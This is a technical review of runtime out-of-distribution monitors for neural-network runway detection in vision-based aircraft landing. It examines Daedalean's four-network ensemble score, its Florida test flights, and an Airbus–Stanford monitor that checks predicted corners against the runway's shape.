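# Detecting Unfamiliar Airports at Runtime in Learned Landing Systems

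## How a learned landing system sees a runway, and what makes an airport unfamiliar

A vision-based landing system uses an onboard camera to work out the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Airliners can already land automatically, but they rely on special equipment that is costly to install and maintain, and automatic landings reduce the number of aircraft an airport can accept per hour. A camera needs little more than a runway with ordinary markings, but the software is difficult to build. Current designs find the runway with a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer, and those images cover only some airports.

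A learned landing system will eventually approach an airport that was not in its training examples. The network may still work well, or it may place the runway slightly to the left of its true position with no outward sign of error. Engineers therefore propose running a runtime monitor alongside the network to determine during the flight whether the aircraft may use the network's output. If the monitor rejects the output, the aircraft must fall back on another sensor, the pilot, or a go-around, in which it breaks off the landing and climbs away.

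### From camera image to position

An aircraft is six kilometres out, descending at about three degrees towards the aiming point, a pair of painted rectangles about 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. Six numbers describe its position and orientation: its distance along the track, its sideways and vertical angles from the runway, and its roll, pitch and yaw. The landing system must estimate them from an image.

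*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage method, taken from the company Daedalean, for estimating the camera's position and orientation from an image of the runway. First, a detection network draws a box around the runway, and the software crops the image to that box. The second stage marks key features inside the crop, typically the runway's four corners. The third stage searches for the camera position and orientation from which the corners would appear at those pixels. It can do this without machine learning because the runway's true dimensions and location are on record.

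The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a field of view of 60 degrees. At six kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide fills fewer than seven of those pixels. If the system marked the two near corners one pixel too close together and judged distance by width alone, the runway would seem about a kilometre further away than it is. Using all four corners gives the system more information but does not remove the problem. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate that on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels may throw off the estimated position by hundreds of metres, especially along the direction of flight.

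The position estimate can therefore be dangerously wrong even when the predicted box is on the runway and the predicted corners are close to the true ones. A monitor that catches only gross failures, such as a box around a motorway, would miss such errors.

### What changes at a new airport

Engineers train the network on a finite set of images, which can be treated as a sample from a larger population, the training distribution. Images like those in the population are in-distribution, and images unlike them are out-of-distribution, or OOD. OOD is easy to confuse with the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which the designers intend the system to work. For example, the original LARD dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) was built from Google Earth imagery for an ODD with clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard stripes at its start,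 and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. Many airports meet all these conditions but appear nowhere in the training images. At such an airport the aircraft is inside the ODD, so the designers have promised that the system will work, but the image may well be OOD.

Researchers usually sort OOD inputs into two kinds, covariate shift and semantic shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines them with probabilities, where *x* is the image and *y* is the correct answer. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images *p(x)* changes while the relation between image and answer, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. The paper's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under semantic shift, the answers change because a new class of object appears or the definition of a label changes.

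By the formula, a new airport is a covariate shift, because the images change while the definition of a runway corner stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list a very similar case, a car designed for American roads and driven in Britain, among the causes of covariate shift.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) observe in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that most work on covariate shift builds its test sets by adding perturbations such as noise, blur or a change of brightness to existing images. These perturbations change how the image looks but don't change the scene. That makes them a poor test for unfamiliar airports, where the light and camera may be the same as in training but desert has replaced grass, or open water has replaced a city. Ducoffe and colleagues list what varies between airports: the surface, length, width and markings of the runway, and the snow, dirt,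 buildings, water or mountains around it. International standards for markings limit how much the runway itself varies, but they don't cover its surroundings.

Semantic shift does not fit well either, because the network still has one class of object to find and that object is present. However, some definitions of semantic shift include new attributes of a known class, and an oddly proportioned runway might qualify. It is therefore useful to have a separate term, geographic shift, for the change in images that comes from being at another place while the task stays the same. A monitor's excellent results on fog and blur do not show how well it would detect an unfamiliar airport.

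Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues tested how much a new airport matters to the network in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, a 2021 study from Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab. They collected the positions that airliners broadcast on approach to Lisbon and rendered 8,000 images from such positions in the flight simulator X-Plane, always at two in the afternoon, under a clear sky, with the wings level. They trained one runway detector on these images and a second on a set with slightly different sampling of positions. They then tested both detectors on seven further sets, each changing one thing: the time of day (from 06:30 to 19:00), roll, pitch, yaw, cloud cover, or the airport, which was Paris-Orly in one set and Hamad International in Qatar in another.

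Changing the airport reduced the detectors' performance by far the most. Their average precision, a score that rewards boxes which closely overlap the true runway, dropped sharply at Orly and fell to a fraction of its Lisbon value at Hamad. Clouds, time of day and aircraft attitude had much milder effects. Lindén and colleagues concluded that airport location is the most critical parameter to vary in training data.

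That conclusion needs some care. A detector trained only on Lisbon cannot separate what is common to runways from what is peculiar to Lisbon, so the design is close to a worst case. The study tested only two new airports. It did not cover fog or night, and Lindén and colleagues dropped rain because the simulator drew it incorrectly, so the ranking holds only among fairly mild alternatives. They remark that Orly looks more like Lisbon than Hamad does, and the detectors lost less performance at Orly. If that pattern held widely, a measure of visual resemblance would be a useful warning, but two airports are too few to establish it.

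The LARD datasets let researchers study more realistic training sets. The first version has 14,433 training images of 32 runways at 16 airports. Its synthetic test set has 2,212 images of 79 runways at 40 airports, all of them held-out, meaning that they appear only in the test set. For *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha and colleagues began with the 300 busiest airports in the world and discarded those with poor satellite imagery, which left 260 airports with about 980 runways. They rendered the approaches with five tools (three based on satellite maps, two flight simulators) and kept around 110,000 images. The first version covered only airports with a single runway. The second also includes airports with several runways, which handle about 80% of commercial traffic. Half of the airports are for training and half for testing.

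On this test half, a detector from Bougacha and colleagues reached an average precision of 0.97 when a box had to overlap the true runway by only half, and 0.70 when averaged over stricter requirements. These held-out airports produced nothing like the collapse at Hamad. Variety in training evidently helps, although the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Bougacha and colleagues did not compare airports inside and outside the training set, so how much unfamiliarity lowers precision remains unknown. Their held-out airports are also only mildly unfamiliar, since they passed the same filter as the training airports, which selected busy, well-photographed airports in clear daylight.

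Bougacha and colleagues compared image sources. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from other sources, even though the approaches were to the same set of airports. A monitor might also react to a change of rendering software, and an experimenter could mistake this for sensitivity to new airports.

### Three questions a monitor might answer

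The word "unfamiliar" runs together three questions that a monitor might be there to answer.

The system can check whether an airport was in its training data without analyzing images, by comparing the destination in the flight plan with the engineers' list of training airports. A manufacturer could restrict the system to listed airports, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, explicitly allows for geographical limits in its definition of the operational design domain (ODD). But this restriction gives up much of the benefit of a system that needs nothing from the airport. The list also goes out of date, because airports repaint and renew their markings and may no longer look the way they did in training.

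There is no sharp boundary between images that resemble the training data and images that are out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image classifier that gets 93.7% of ordinary pictures right. At successive levels of added brightness, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and the level at which the pictures stop being in-distribution is a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

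*Is the network's answer wrong here?* Guérin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope, or OMS, if a given network gets it wrong. A network's model scope is the set of inputs *x* for which its output *f(x)* equals the true answer. A second network trained on the same images will probably have a different scope, but the answers to the other two questions will stay the same because the training data has not changed.

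In practice, different tests of unfamiliarity can give different answers. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a runway detector on part of the first LARD dataset and ran it on the 2,212 synthetic test images. All 79 runways were new to the detector, so a check of the training list would have rejected every image. One of the three monitors they ran alongside the detector compared simple image statistics, such as brightness, with those of the training set, and it flagged about 19% of the images. The detector was wrong on about 20%, either missing the runway or drawing a box that failed a fairly strict overlap test. Only about 4% of all images were both flagged by the monitor and handled wrongly by the detector, which is roughly what chance would produce if flags and errors were unrelated.

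Guérin and colleagues make a more general case. They simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every other, and measured how many of a classifier's errors it would catch across 27 OOD datasets and two networks. Even when the OOD images belonged to entirely new classes, on which the network cannot be right, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments, because networks also fail on familiar images. Their own classifier got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. When the OOD images were only altered, the perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the many monitors that judge whether an image is OOD by the network's uncertainty, or by the distance between the image's embedding (the list of numbers by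 which the network represents it) and the embeddings of training images, because neither directly measures whether the image is unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set the thresholds of such monitors, adopts the same standard. This standard seems right but incomplete. An aircraft needs a correct position, and a familiar view is useful only if it helps provide one. But researchers can count errors only on images for which they know the true answer, and a monitor that catches errors well at Lisbon and Orly may do badly at Hamad. A convincing test would therefore count errors at held-out airports and define how large an error is too large. Box overlap is a poor measure of that size, because an error of two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds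 of metres.

### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most monitors compute a single novelty score for each image and reject the image when the score is above a threshold. Suppose a monitor should accept images of airports in the training set and reject images of any other airport. It gives five images of familiar airports the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and four images of unfamiliar airports the scores 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A false alarm occurs when the monitor rejects an image it should accept, and a miss occurs when it accepts an image it should reject.

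| Threshold | False alarms (of 5 familiar images) | Misses (of 4 unfamiliar images) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold removes both kinds of mistake, because the scores overlap. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor rejects against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. In the example, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 17 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

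A monitor's measured performance depends on which images it is supposed to reject. Suppose the network draws a faultless box on an image of a new runway. Rejecting that image is a success if the test is about unfamiliar places, but a false alarm if the test is about errors. Valentin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for a monitor that checks whether their network has found enough runway-related features in the image. They measured this on an artificial dataset that they derived from *LARD 2.0*, and a different choice of images to reject could give quite a different figure.

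Engineers rarely have a good collection of images that the system should reject, so they often set the threshold from the training data alone, for example so that 1% of training images score above it. This gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate at familiar airports, but not of how often the system will fail to flag an unfamiliar one.

Finally, a monitor with a respectable false-alarm rate can still be unusable if unfamiliar airports are rare. The monitor in the middle row of the table raises false alarms on 20% of familiar images and misses 25% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose it judges each approach once, and 10 of every 1,000 approaches are to unfamiliar airports. It will catch seven or eight of those 10, but it will also raise about 198 false alarms on the other 990, so about 96% of its alarms will be false. The AUROC of 0.85 does not reflect this problem because it does not depend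 on how common unfamiliar airports are. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify the false-alarm rate a monitor must meet at a stated detection rate. For a landing system, it would also help to know how often the aircraft will fly to unfamiliar airports.

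## Daedalean's landing system: disagreement among four networks as an alarm

Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, built a Visual Landing System for small private aircraft and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes the system's design, its runtime monitor and two test flights. The monitor runs an ensemble of four networks trained for the same task and computes a novelty score from their uncertainty, which includes how far they disagree.

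The system was still in development in 2021, and its results are now dated. They are still useful for studying unfamiliar airports because, in the same project, Balduzzi and colleagues tested the novelty score and measured the networks' errors on runways missing from the training data, although they never compared the two.

### From a crop of the runway to six numbers

The system's operational design domain covers approaches in daylight with at least four kilometres of visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles (about 3.7 kilometres to 550 metres) before the start of the runway. The runway must be hard-surfaced, have visible markings and be listed in an onboard database. None of these conditions concerns the airport's surroundings.

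The system has the same three stages as the Daedalean method that *LARD 2.0* describes. A forward-facing camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second, and conventional software tracks the detected runways from frame to frame. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the system resizes the crop around it to 128 × 128 pixels. The second stage, the runway extractor, estimates six parameters from the crop, the number needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation.

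The extractor in the 2021 version estimates six parameters. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the two sides of the runway would meet if they continued towards the horizon. The other four are three angles that describe how the runway lies in the image, and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the start of the runway. The extractor estimates these instead of the runway's corners because trees can hide a corner, and a small error in one corner can shift the estimated altitude considerably.

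A fixed formula converts these six parameters into position and orientation. The formula needs the runway's true width from the database, because a narrow runway nearby and a wide one farther away can look the same to a single camera. A Kalman filter then smooths the result by combining successive noisy measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves.

The extractor uses four networks to estimate the parameters. They have the same architecture, with about 2.25 million weights each, and are trained in the same way on the same data. They differ only in their random starting weights. For each crop, each network outputs 27 numbers. Six are its estimates of the parameters, and the other 21 determine a 6 × 6 covariance matrix. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variance of each parameter (the expected squared error), and the other entries describe how the errors in each pair of parameters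 vary together. The matrix is symmetric, so 21 numbers are enough to determine all 36 entries.

### Uncertainty from the image and uncertainty from the network

Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the measurement itself. A distant runway covers few pixels and fog blurs its edges, so even a perfect network or a careful human annotator could not locate it exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network. If it was trained on too few images of some kind to determine the right answer for them, several networks that all fit the training data well may give different answers. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

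In principle, an unfamiliar airport on a clear day involves high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. The runway is sharp in the image, but the networks have learned little about runways that look like it.

Each network learns to predict the aleatoric part through the penalty that it receives in training. For a single parameter, if the network's estimate is off by *e* and its predicted variance is *V*, the penalty is, apart from a constant,

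½ log *V* + *e*² / (2*V*).

A large *V* raises the first term, and a small *V* combined with a large error raises the second. For a given error, the sum is lowest when *V* equals *e*². The network therefore learns to output a variance close to the typical squared error for each kind of training image. But the penalty applies only to training images, so on other kinds of images the predicted variance may rise or stay as low as it was on familiar runways.

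Balduzzi and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a method from a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell. Four networks trained from different starting weights should give nearly the same estimate where the training data determine the answer. Elsewhere their estimates may differ, and the spread serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### How the score combines the two

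For each parameter, network *m* outputs an estimate *g*ₘ with variance *V*ₘ. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the four outputs as a mixture with equal weights, as if picking one of the four networks at random and drawing a value from the bell curve it predicts. The mean of the mixture is the average of the four estimates, *g* = ¼ Σ *g*ₘ.

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For network *m* the mean of the square is *V*ₘ + *g*ₘ². The combined variance is therefore

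*V* = ¼ Σ (*V*ₘ + *g*ₘ²) − *g*².

Since ¼ Σ *g*ₘ² − *g*² equals ¼ Σ (*g*ₘ − *g*)², the same formula can be written as

*V* = ¼ Σ *V*ₘ + ¼ Σ (*g*ₘ − *g*)².

The first sum is the average variance the networks predict, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement among the networks, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. With six parameters, the squares become 6 × 6 matrices, and the derivation is otherwise the same.

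Some of the six parameters are measured in pixels and others in angles. To make them comparable, Balduzzi and colleagues divide the entry of the covariance matrix for parameters *i* and *j* by *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, where *s*ᵢ² is the average combined variance of parameter *i* over the training images. The novelty score is the size of the resulting matrix, which they measure in their test by the 2-norm. For a covariance matrix, this is the largest variance in any direction. With one parameter, the score is *V* / *s*², so training images score 1 on average.

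As an invented example, suppose the parameter is an angle in degrees, *s*² is 0.40, and the threshold is 2. The true angle is 10 degrees in the first three rows below and 14 degrees in the last.

| Situation | Four estimates | Average predicted variance | Disagreement | Combined variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar runway, clear | 9.8, 10.0, 10.0, 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
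| Familiar runway, haze | 9.6, 10.0, 10.0, 10.4 | 1.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 3.2 |
| New runway, networks differ | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 7.0 |
| New runway, networks err alike | 9.8, 10.0, 10.0, 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

The monitor rejects the hazy view of a familiar runway. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and mention an alternative score that subtracts the average predicted variance and keeps only the disagreement. Dividing the disagreement by the same 0.40 gives 0.05, 0.2, 6.25 and 0.05 for the four rows, so a threshold of 2 would now accept the hazy view. This is better for catching unfamiliar places, but less clearly better for catching wrong answers, since haze makes the estimates less reliable.

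Neither score detects the error in the last row, where all four networks are off by about 4 degrees. The average squared error of the four networks always equals the squared error of their mean plus their disagreement. In this row, that is 16 + 0.02 = 16.02. The disagreement is only 0.02 because it doesn't include error that the networks share.

The main question about this method is how often the networks make the same errors. All four have the same architecture and were trained on the same images, so they could easily learn the same wrong habit. Balduzzi and colleagues write that one must justify that the networks have no common failure modes. As justification, they cite the 2017 paper, which found that different starting weights lead to different failures, and they leave examining their own four networks to a full safety assessment.

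### The test used crops without a runway

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the score on crops that the monitor should reject and crops that it should accept. The first group consisted of false detections, crops without a runway that the runway detector had produced in flight. The second group came from the validation set, images kept out of training to check the networks. A plot of the scores shows the two groups clearly separated.

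They expressed the threshold as a fraction of the 99th percentile of the training scores (the value that 1% of training images exceed) and gave precision and recall for three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| 0.66 | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 |

They chose 0.66, which has the highest product of recall and precision.

The monitor accepted 96.4% of the runway crops and raised false alarms on the other 3.6%, and 98.6% of the crops it accepted contained a runway. The positive class in the table must be accepted runway crops, even though the accompanying text calls a rejected runway crop a false positive. In most work on OOD detection, the positive class is the OOD images, and recall is the share of them that the monitor catches. Recall would then fall as the threshold rises, because the monitor would catch fewer OOD images, but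 the table shows recall rising with the threshold.

Neither figure is the miss rate, the share of runway-free crops that the monitor accepted. Balduzzi and colleagues do not give the number of runway-free crops in the test, which is needed to calculate it, but their table sets an upper limit. At a threshold of 0.66, the monitor accepted 96.4% of validation crops and about 1.4 runway-free crops per 100 validation crops. At 1.06, it accepted about 14 runway-free crops per 100 validation crops, so the test must have contained at least that many. The miss rate at 0.66 was therefore at most about a tenth. That is a respectable result, though it looks slightly better than it should because they appear to have chosen the threshold using the same images that supplied the figures.

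The false alarms were unevenly spread, and all the examples that Balduzzi and colleagues show are of runways that are hard to see, very far away or very close. A stricter threshold shortens the distance over which the system gives guidance, and they describe their choice as a compromise between that distance and protection against false detections.

The test is sensible for its own purpose. During the Florida flights, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway with two ends, and a monitor should reject such a crop. But a crop with no runway is an example of semantic shift, or simply of a mistake earlier in the system, and has little in common with a real runway in unfamiliar surroundings.

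Balduzzi and colleagues report results only for the combined variance, not for disagreement alone, so the test also doesn't show which part of the score separated the two groups. A single network's predicted variance might have separated them nearly as well. They also don't evaluate a monitor for the first network, which searches the full image for runways, because they say such a monitor would be similar. At a new airport, that network might be the first to fail, by missing the runway or selecting a nearby road instead.

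### What happened on runways missing from the training data

Daedalean had collected over 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States and added some 30,000 synthetic ones. The validation data consisted of six sets of about 2,000 images each. One held random real images from the training approaches and another held synthetic images. Three held complete approaches that were kept out of training, although the training data included other approaches to the same runways (Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida). The sixth held approaches to runways that did not appear in the training data.

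The test of the monitor counted the whole validation set as in-distribution, including images of unseen runways. Rejecting one of those images was therefore a false alarm, and Balduzzi and colleagues chose a threshold that kept false alarms rare. If they pooled the six sets, the monitor rejected 3.6% of some 12,000 images, or about 430. Even if all of these showed unseen runways, they would make up less than 22% of the unseen-runway set, so the monitor must have accepted at least 78% of it.

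That is not a good outcome, because the networks were much less accurate there than on known runways. The table compares two of the six parameters. It also gives the share of errors smaller than one predicted standard deviation (the square root of the predicted variance). This share should be about 68% if the predicted uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual spread of the errors.

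| Validation images | Vanishing point, vertical: median error | Within one standard deviation | Left-right angle: median error | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, known runways | 1.6 pixels | 73% | 0.4° | 78% |
| Brno, known runway, new approach | 6.2 pixels | 23% | 0.9° | 42% |
| Unseen runways | 16.8 pixels | 23% | 1.7° | 22% |

The typical vertical error was ten times as large on the unseen runways as on random images of known ones, and the worst 5% of errors exceeded 292 pixels, compared with 17 for the known ones. The predicted uncertainty did not increase enough to match. Four out of five errors in the left-right angle were larger than the predicted standard deviation, when about one in three should have been.

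This is the most relevant evidence in the document for a monitor at a new airport, because the novelty score is built from the predicted variance, which proved too small. The evidence is not conclusive, because the predicted variance might have risen enough to trigger the alarm while still understating the true errors. Another reason for caution is that vertical errors exceeded the predicted uncertainty just as often at Brno, where the runway was known. Balduzzi and colleagues also took these figures after 275 rounds of training, and the four networks used to test the monitor may have differed from the ones measured then.

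The paper's explanation for the results on unseen runways is that the model "memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set". The errors on those runways varied more and had medians away from zero, so the networks tended to err in a consistent direction. The paper analyzes the left-right angle further because the estimated position is fairly sensitive to it. It proposes data from more runways, a simpler network or stronger random alterations of the training images as remedies.

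The errors on one runway were bad enough that they left it out of a later table, in which they summarise the validation errors and derive limits on the errors to expect in operation. These errors had a marked bias that would have put a vertical offset into the predicted glide path, and they think the most likely cause is a lack of training data. Their simulations of complete approaches draw random errors from this table, so the simulations also describe only runways like the remaining ones. The omission matters for the Kalman filter too, because the filter assumes that errors average out to zero over time, which a bias lasting the whole approach does not do.

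Balduzzi and colleagues give no novelty score for this runway, but there are reasons to doubt that the score would have flagged it. They calculated the errors in that table from the average of the four estimates. If the networks had erred in different directions, averaging would have cancelled much of the bias, so the networks largely shared the bias that remained, as in the last row of the invented example. Balduzzi and colleagues had also divided each error by its predicted standard deviation, and the bias still stood out, so the predicted variance had not grown enough to account for it.

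However, the ensemble's uncertainty was too large on the training images and on the validation images as a whole, mainly because the networks disagreed more than their errors warranted. This surprised Balduzzi and colleagues, who had expected four such similar networks to agree too much. They suspected some instability in the models. The networks might therefore have disagreed at the missing runway too. The scores for that runway would show whether they did.

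Another experiment tested how blurring parts of the image changed the estimated position. Blurring the runway generally degraded the estimate far more than blurring everything around it, which suggests that the networks mostly used the runway itself and that new surroundings alone would not necessarily cause large errors. But the experiment used three runways that the networks already knew, Buochs, Brno and Valkaria. At Buochs, as the aircraft came closer, the areas around the runway influenced the estimate more and the corners influenced it less.

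The data had gaps that would matter at a very different airport. Balduzzi and colleagues found no runway wider than 50 metres in it and still had to collect images with desert backgrounds. They estimate that a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view and six weeks of work by 20 annotators. That understates the difficulty for unfamiliar airports, because a million images of 14 airports still cover only 14 airports. A limit on future errors that treats those images as independent samples is weak evidence of how the system would perform at a new airport.

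### The Florida flights

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made two flights along the Atlantic coast of Florida with FAA staff on board. A pilot flew the aircraft while the system displayed guidance. The OOD monitor was off because Daedalean had not finished implementing it, so the flights provide evidence about the networks at a new airport but not about the monitor.

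The new airport was Vero Beach, whose parallel runways, 12L and 12R, were not in the training data. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean’s Visual Landing System* (2021) describes a company video of eight landings from that month, some labeled "trained runway" and others "untrained runway". The Vero Beach runways were still only mildly unfamiliar, because the training data included about 20,000 images from over 40 approaches that Daedalean had earlier recorded in the same part of Florida.

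During the first flight, around midday in clear weather, the system performed well on two approaches to 12L. On two others it detected several runways at once, and the parallel runway came into view first, so the system never locked onto the right one. Its uncertainty estimates were very high and it gave no guidance. This was a useful alarm of a sort, but other checks raised it, and they did so because the system confused two runways, not because either was unfamiliar.

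The second flight began shortly before sunset. Its first three approaches were to 12R, with the sun in the camera's view and severe glare. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well on all three, including one with deliberately sharp turns. On the first approach, the system placed the aircraft slightly too near and too low because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong. A monitor that checks only images could not have caught this error, because nothing in the image was unusual.

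On two of the later approaches, the sixth and the eighth, the system locked onto something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which runway this was. The main text says that all the approaches after the third were to a runway at Sebastian, which had only two approaches in the training data. The captions in the appendix assign every approach of the second flight to 12R. If the captions are right, the system gave wrong guidance twice at a runway it had never seen, which contradicts the good report in the main text. Balduzzi and colleagues add that the current system "easily classifies this situation" and withholds guidance, but they give no scores. The claim is plausible, because a crop beside the runway resembles the false detections in their test.

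AVweb (2022), an aviation news site, carried Daedalean's announcement when the FAA published the document in May 2022. According to the accompanying summary, the system identified both trained and untrained runways under various challenging conditions. The approaches to 12R support this, if the main text describes them correctly. However, the FAA's pilots stated that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. All the evidence on untrained runways comes from a single new airport near the ones in the training data. The flights also had no precise reference, only a GPS track to which Balduzzi and colleagues assign an uncertainty of 10 metres.

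### Ensembles since 2021

Research on other kinds of images has since weakened the idea that disagreement is the natural signal of unfamiliarity. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this idea on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured disagreement by mutual information, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Daedalean's alternative score uses the same subtraction.

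Xia and Bouganis found that on some datasets this measure did 30 to 40% worse than the uncertainty of a single network, judged by the share of OOD images each method wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. They agree that ensembles detect OOD images better than single networks, but they attribute this to the fact that telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones is itself a classification task, and combining several different classifiers usually improves the result. They therefore recommend computing a detection score for each network and averaging the scores.

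This supports Daedalean's decision to use the combined variance and is a reason not to switch to disagreement alone without testing it first. The evidence is indirect because Xia and Bouganis studied networks that assign labels, while the runway extractor estimates continuous quantities.

The gain from extra networks may also be small. One experiment in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) used a standard network trained on ImageNet, four sets of OOD images, and a score based on the network's highest class probability. Going from one network to four raised the AUROC by between 1.2 and 1.7 points on each set, for example from 87.5 to 89.1 on the easiest (100 is perfect). Four networks also need roughly four times the computing power, which can be scarce in a small aircraft. Daedalean's onboard computer in Florida ran the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds,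 so the system lost track of the runway during sharp turns.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Ducoffe et al., 2025) presents another way to express uncertainty during landing, applying conformal prediction to the box that a detector draws around the runway. The method uses a separate set of images with known answers to measure how much margin the boxes need to contain the true runway at a chosen rate, then adds that margin to every new box. It works with any detector and needs no ensemble. However, its guarantee holds only if new images come from the same population as the separate set, and images of an unfamiliar airport may not.

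*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes networks trained on about 10,000 LARD images to locate the runway's four corners, an approach Daedalean avoided. It assesses the networks' calibration and their ability to detect their own incorrect outputs. With a suitable output stage, their average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels on crops of 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers could now also train an ensemble like Daedalean's on LARD and report its score and position error for each held-out airport.

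## Airbus and Stanford's corner detector: checking predictions against the runway's known shape

Daedalean's monitor measures disagreement among four networks. Engineers can also check a single network's predictions against the runway's known length and width, because these dimensions allow its four corners to appear in a photograph only in certain arrangements. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Romeo Valentin, Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University and A³, an Airbus unit, build a runtime monitor on this constraint, using a statistical test from satellite navigation.

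### Corners with error ranges

The system takes a 224 × 224 pixel crop that contains the runway. A network converts the crop into a coarse grid of features, and a small extra layer computes a heat map for each corner, with a score for how well each grid cell fits the corner's location. The system converts these scores into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the cells' positions. If column 10 has a weight of 0.75 and column 11 a weight of 0.25, the estimate is column 10.25. This operation, called Soft Argmax, can locate a corner to within a fraction of a pixel, whereas choosing the cell with the highest score would limit the precision to the size of a cell.

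The network also predicts a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner. It learns them by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, as Daedalean's networks do. For a coordinate with error *e* and predicted variance *V*, this is ½ *e*²/*V* + ½ log *V*, plus a constant.

The formula printed in the paper lacks the second ½. Using it would make the best *V* equal to *e*²/2 instead of *e*², and the predicted standard deviations would be about 29% too small. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for a later Airbus system that adds error ranges to a finished corner detector. The missing ½ may be only a misprint. A network trained with the printed formula would need its error ranges widened by about 41%, but Valentin, Katz and colleagues found that about 20% was enough.

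### Fitting a position and measuring what is left over

The software fits a camera position and orientation to the four predicted corners, giving less weight to those with large predicted errors. It then uses this fit to calculate where the real corners should appear in the image, and compares these points with the network's predictions. The differences are called residuals.

Satellite receivers use the same idea under the name receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites are enough to find its position. With six satellites, it has two extra measurements. If one signal is badly wrong, usually no position agrees with all six, so the receiver can detect the fault without knowing its true position.

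Four corners give eight measurements, because each has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. That leaves two spare measurements, or two degrees of freedom. The monitor divides each residual *r* by its predicted standard deviation *σ* and adds up the squares:

*T* = Σ (*r*ᵢ / *σ*ᵢ)², summed over the eight coordinates.

If the errors are independent, follow bell curves and have the predicted sizes, *T* closely follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its average is then about 2, and it exceeds a value *t* with probability of about *e*^(−*t*/2). To reject 1% of sound predictions, the threshold must satisfy *e*^(−*t*/2) = 0.01, so *t* = −2 ln 0.01 ≈ 9.21.

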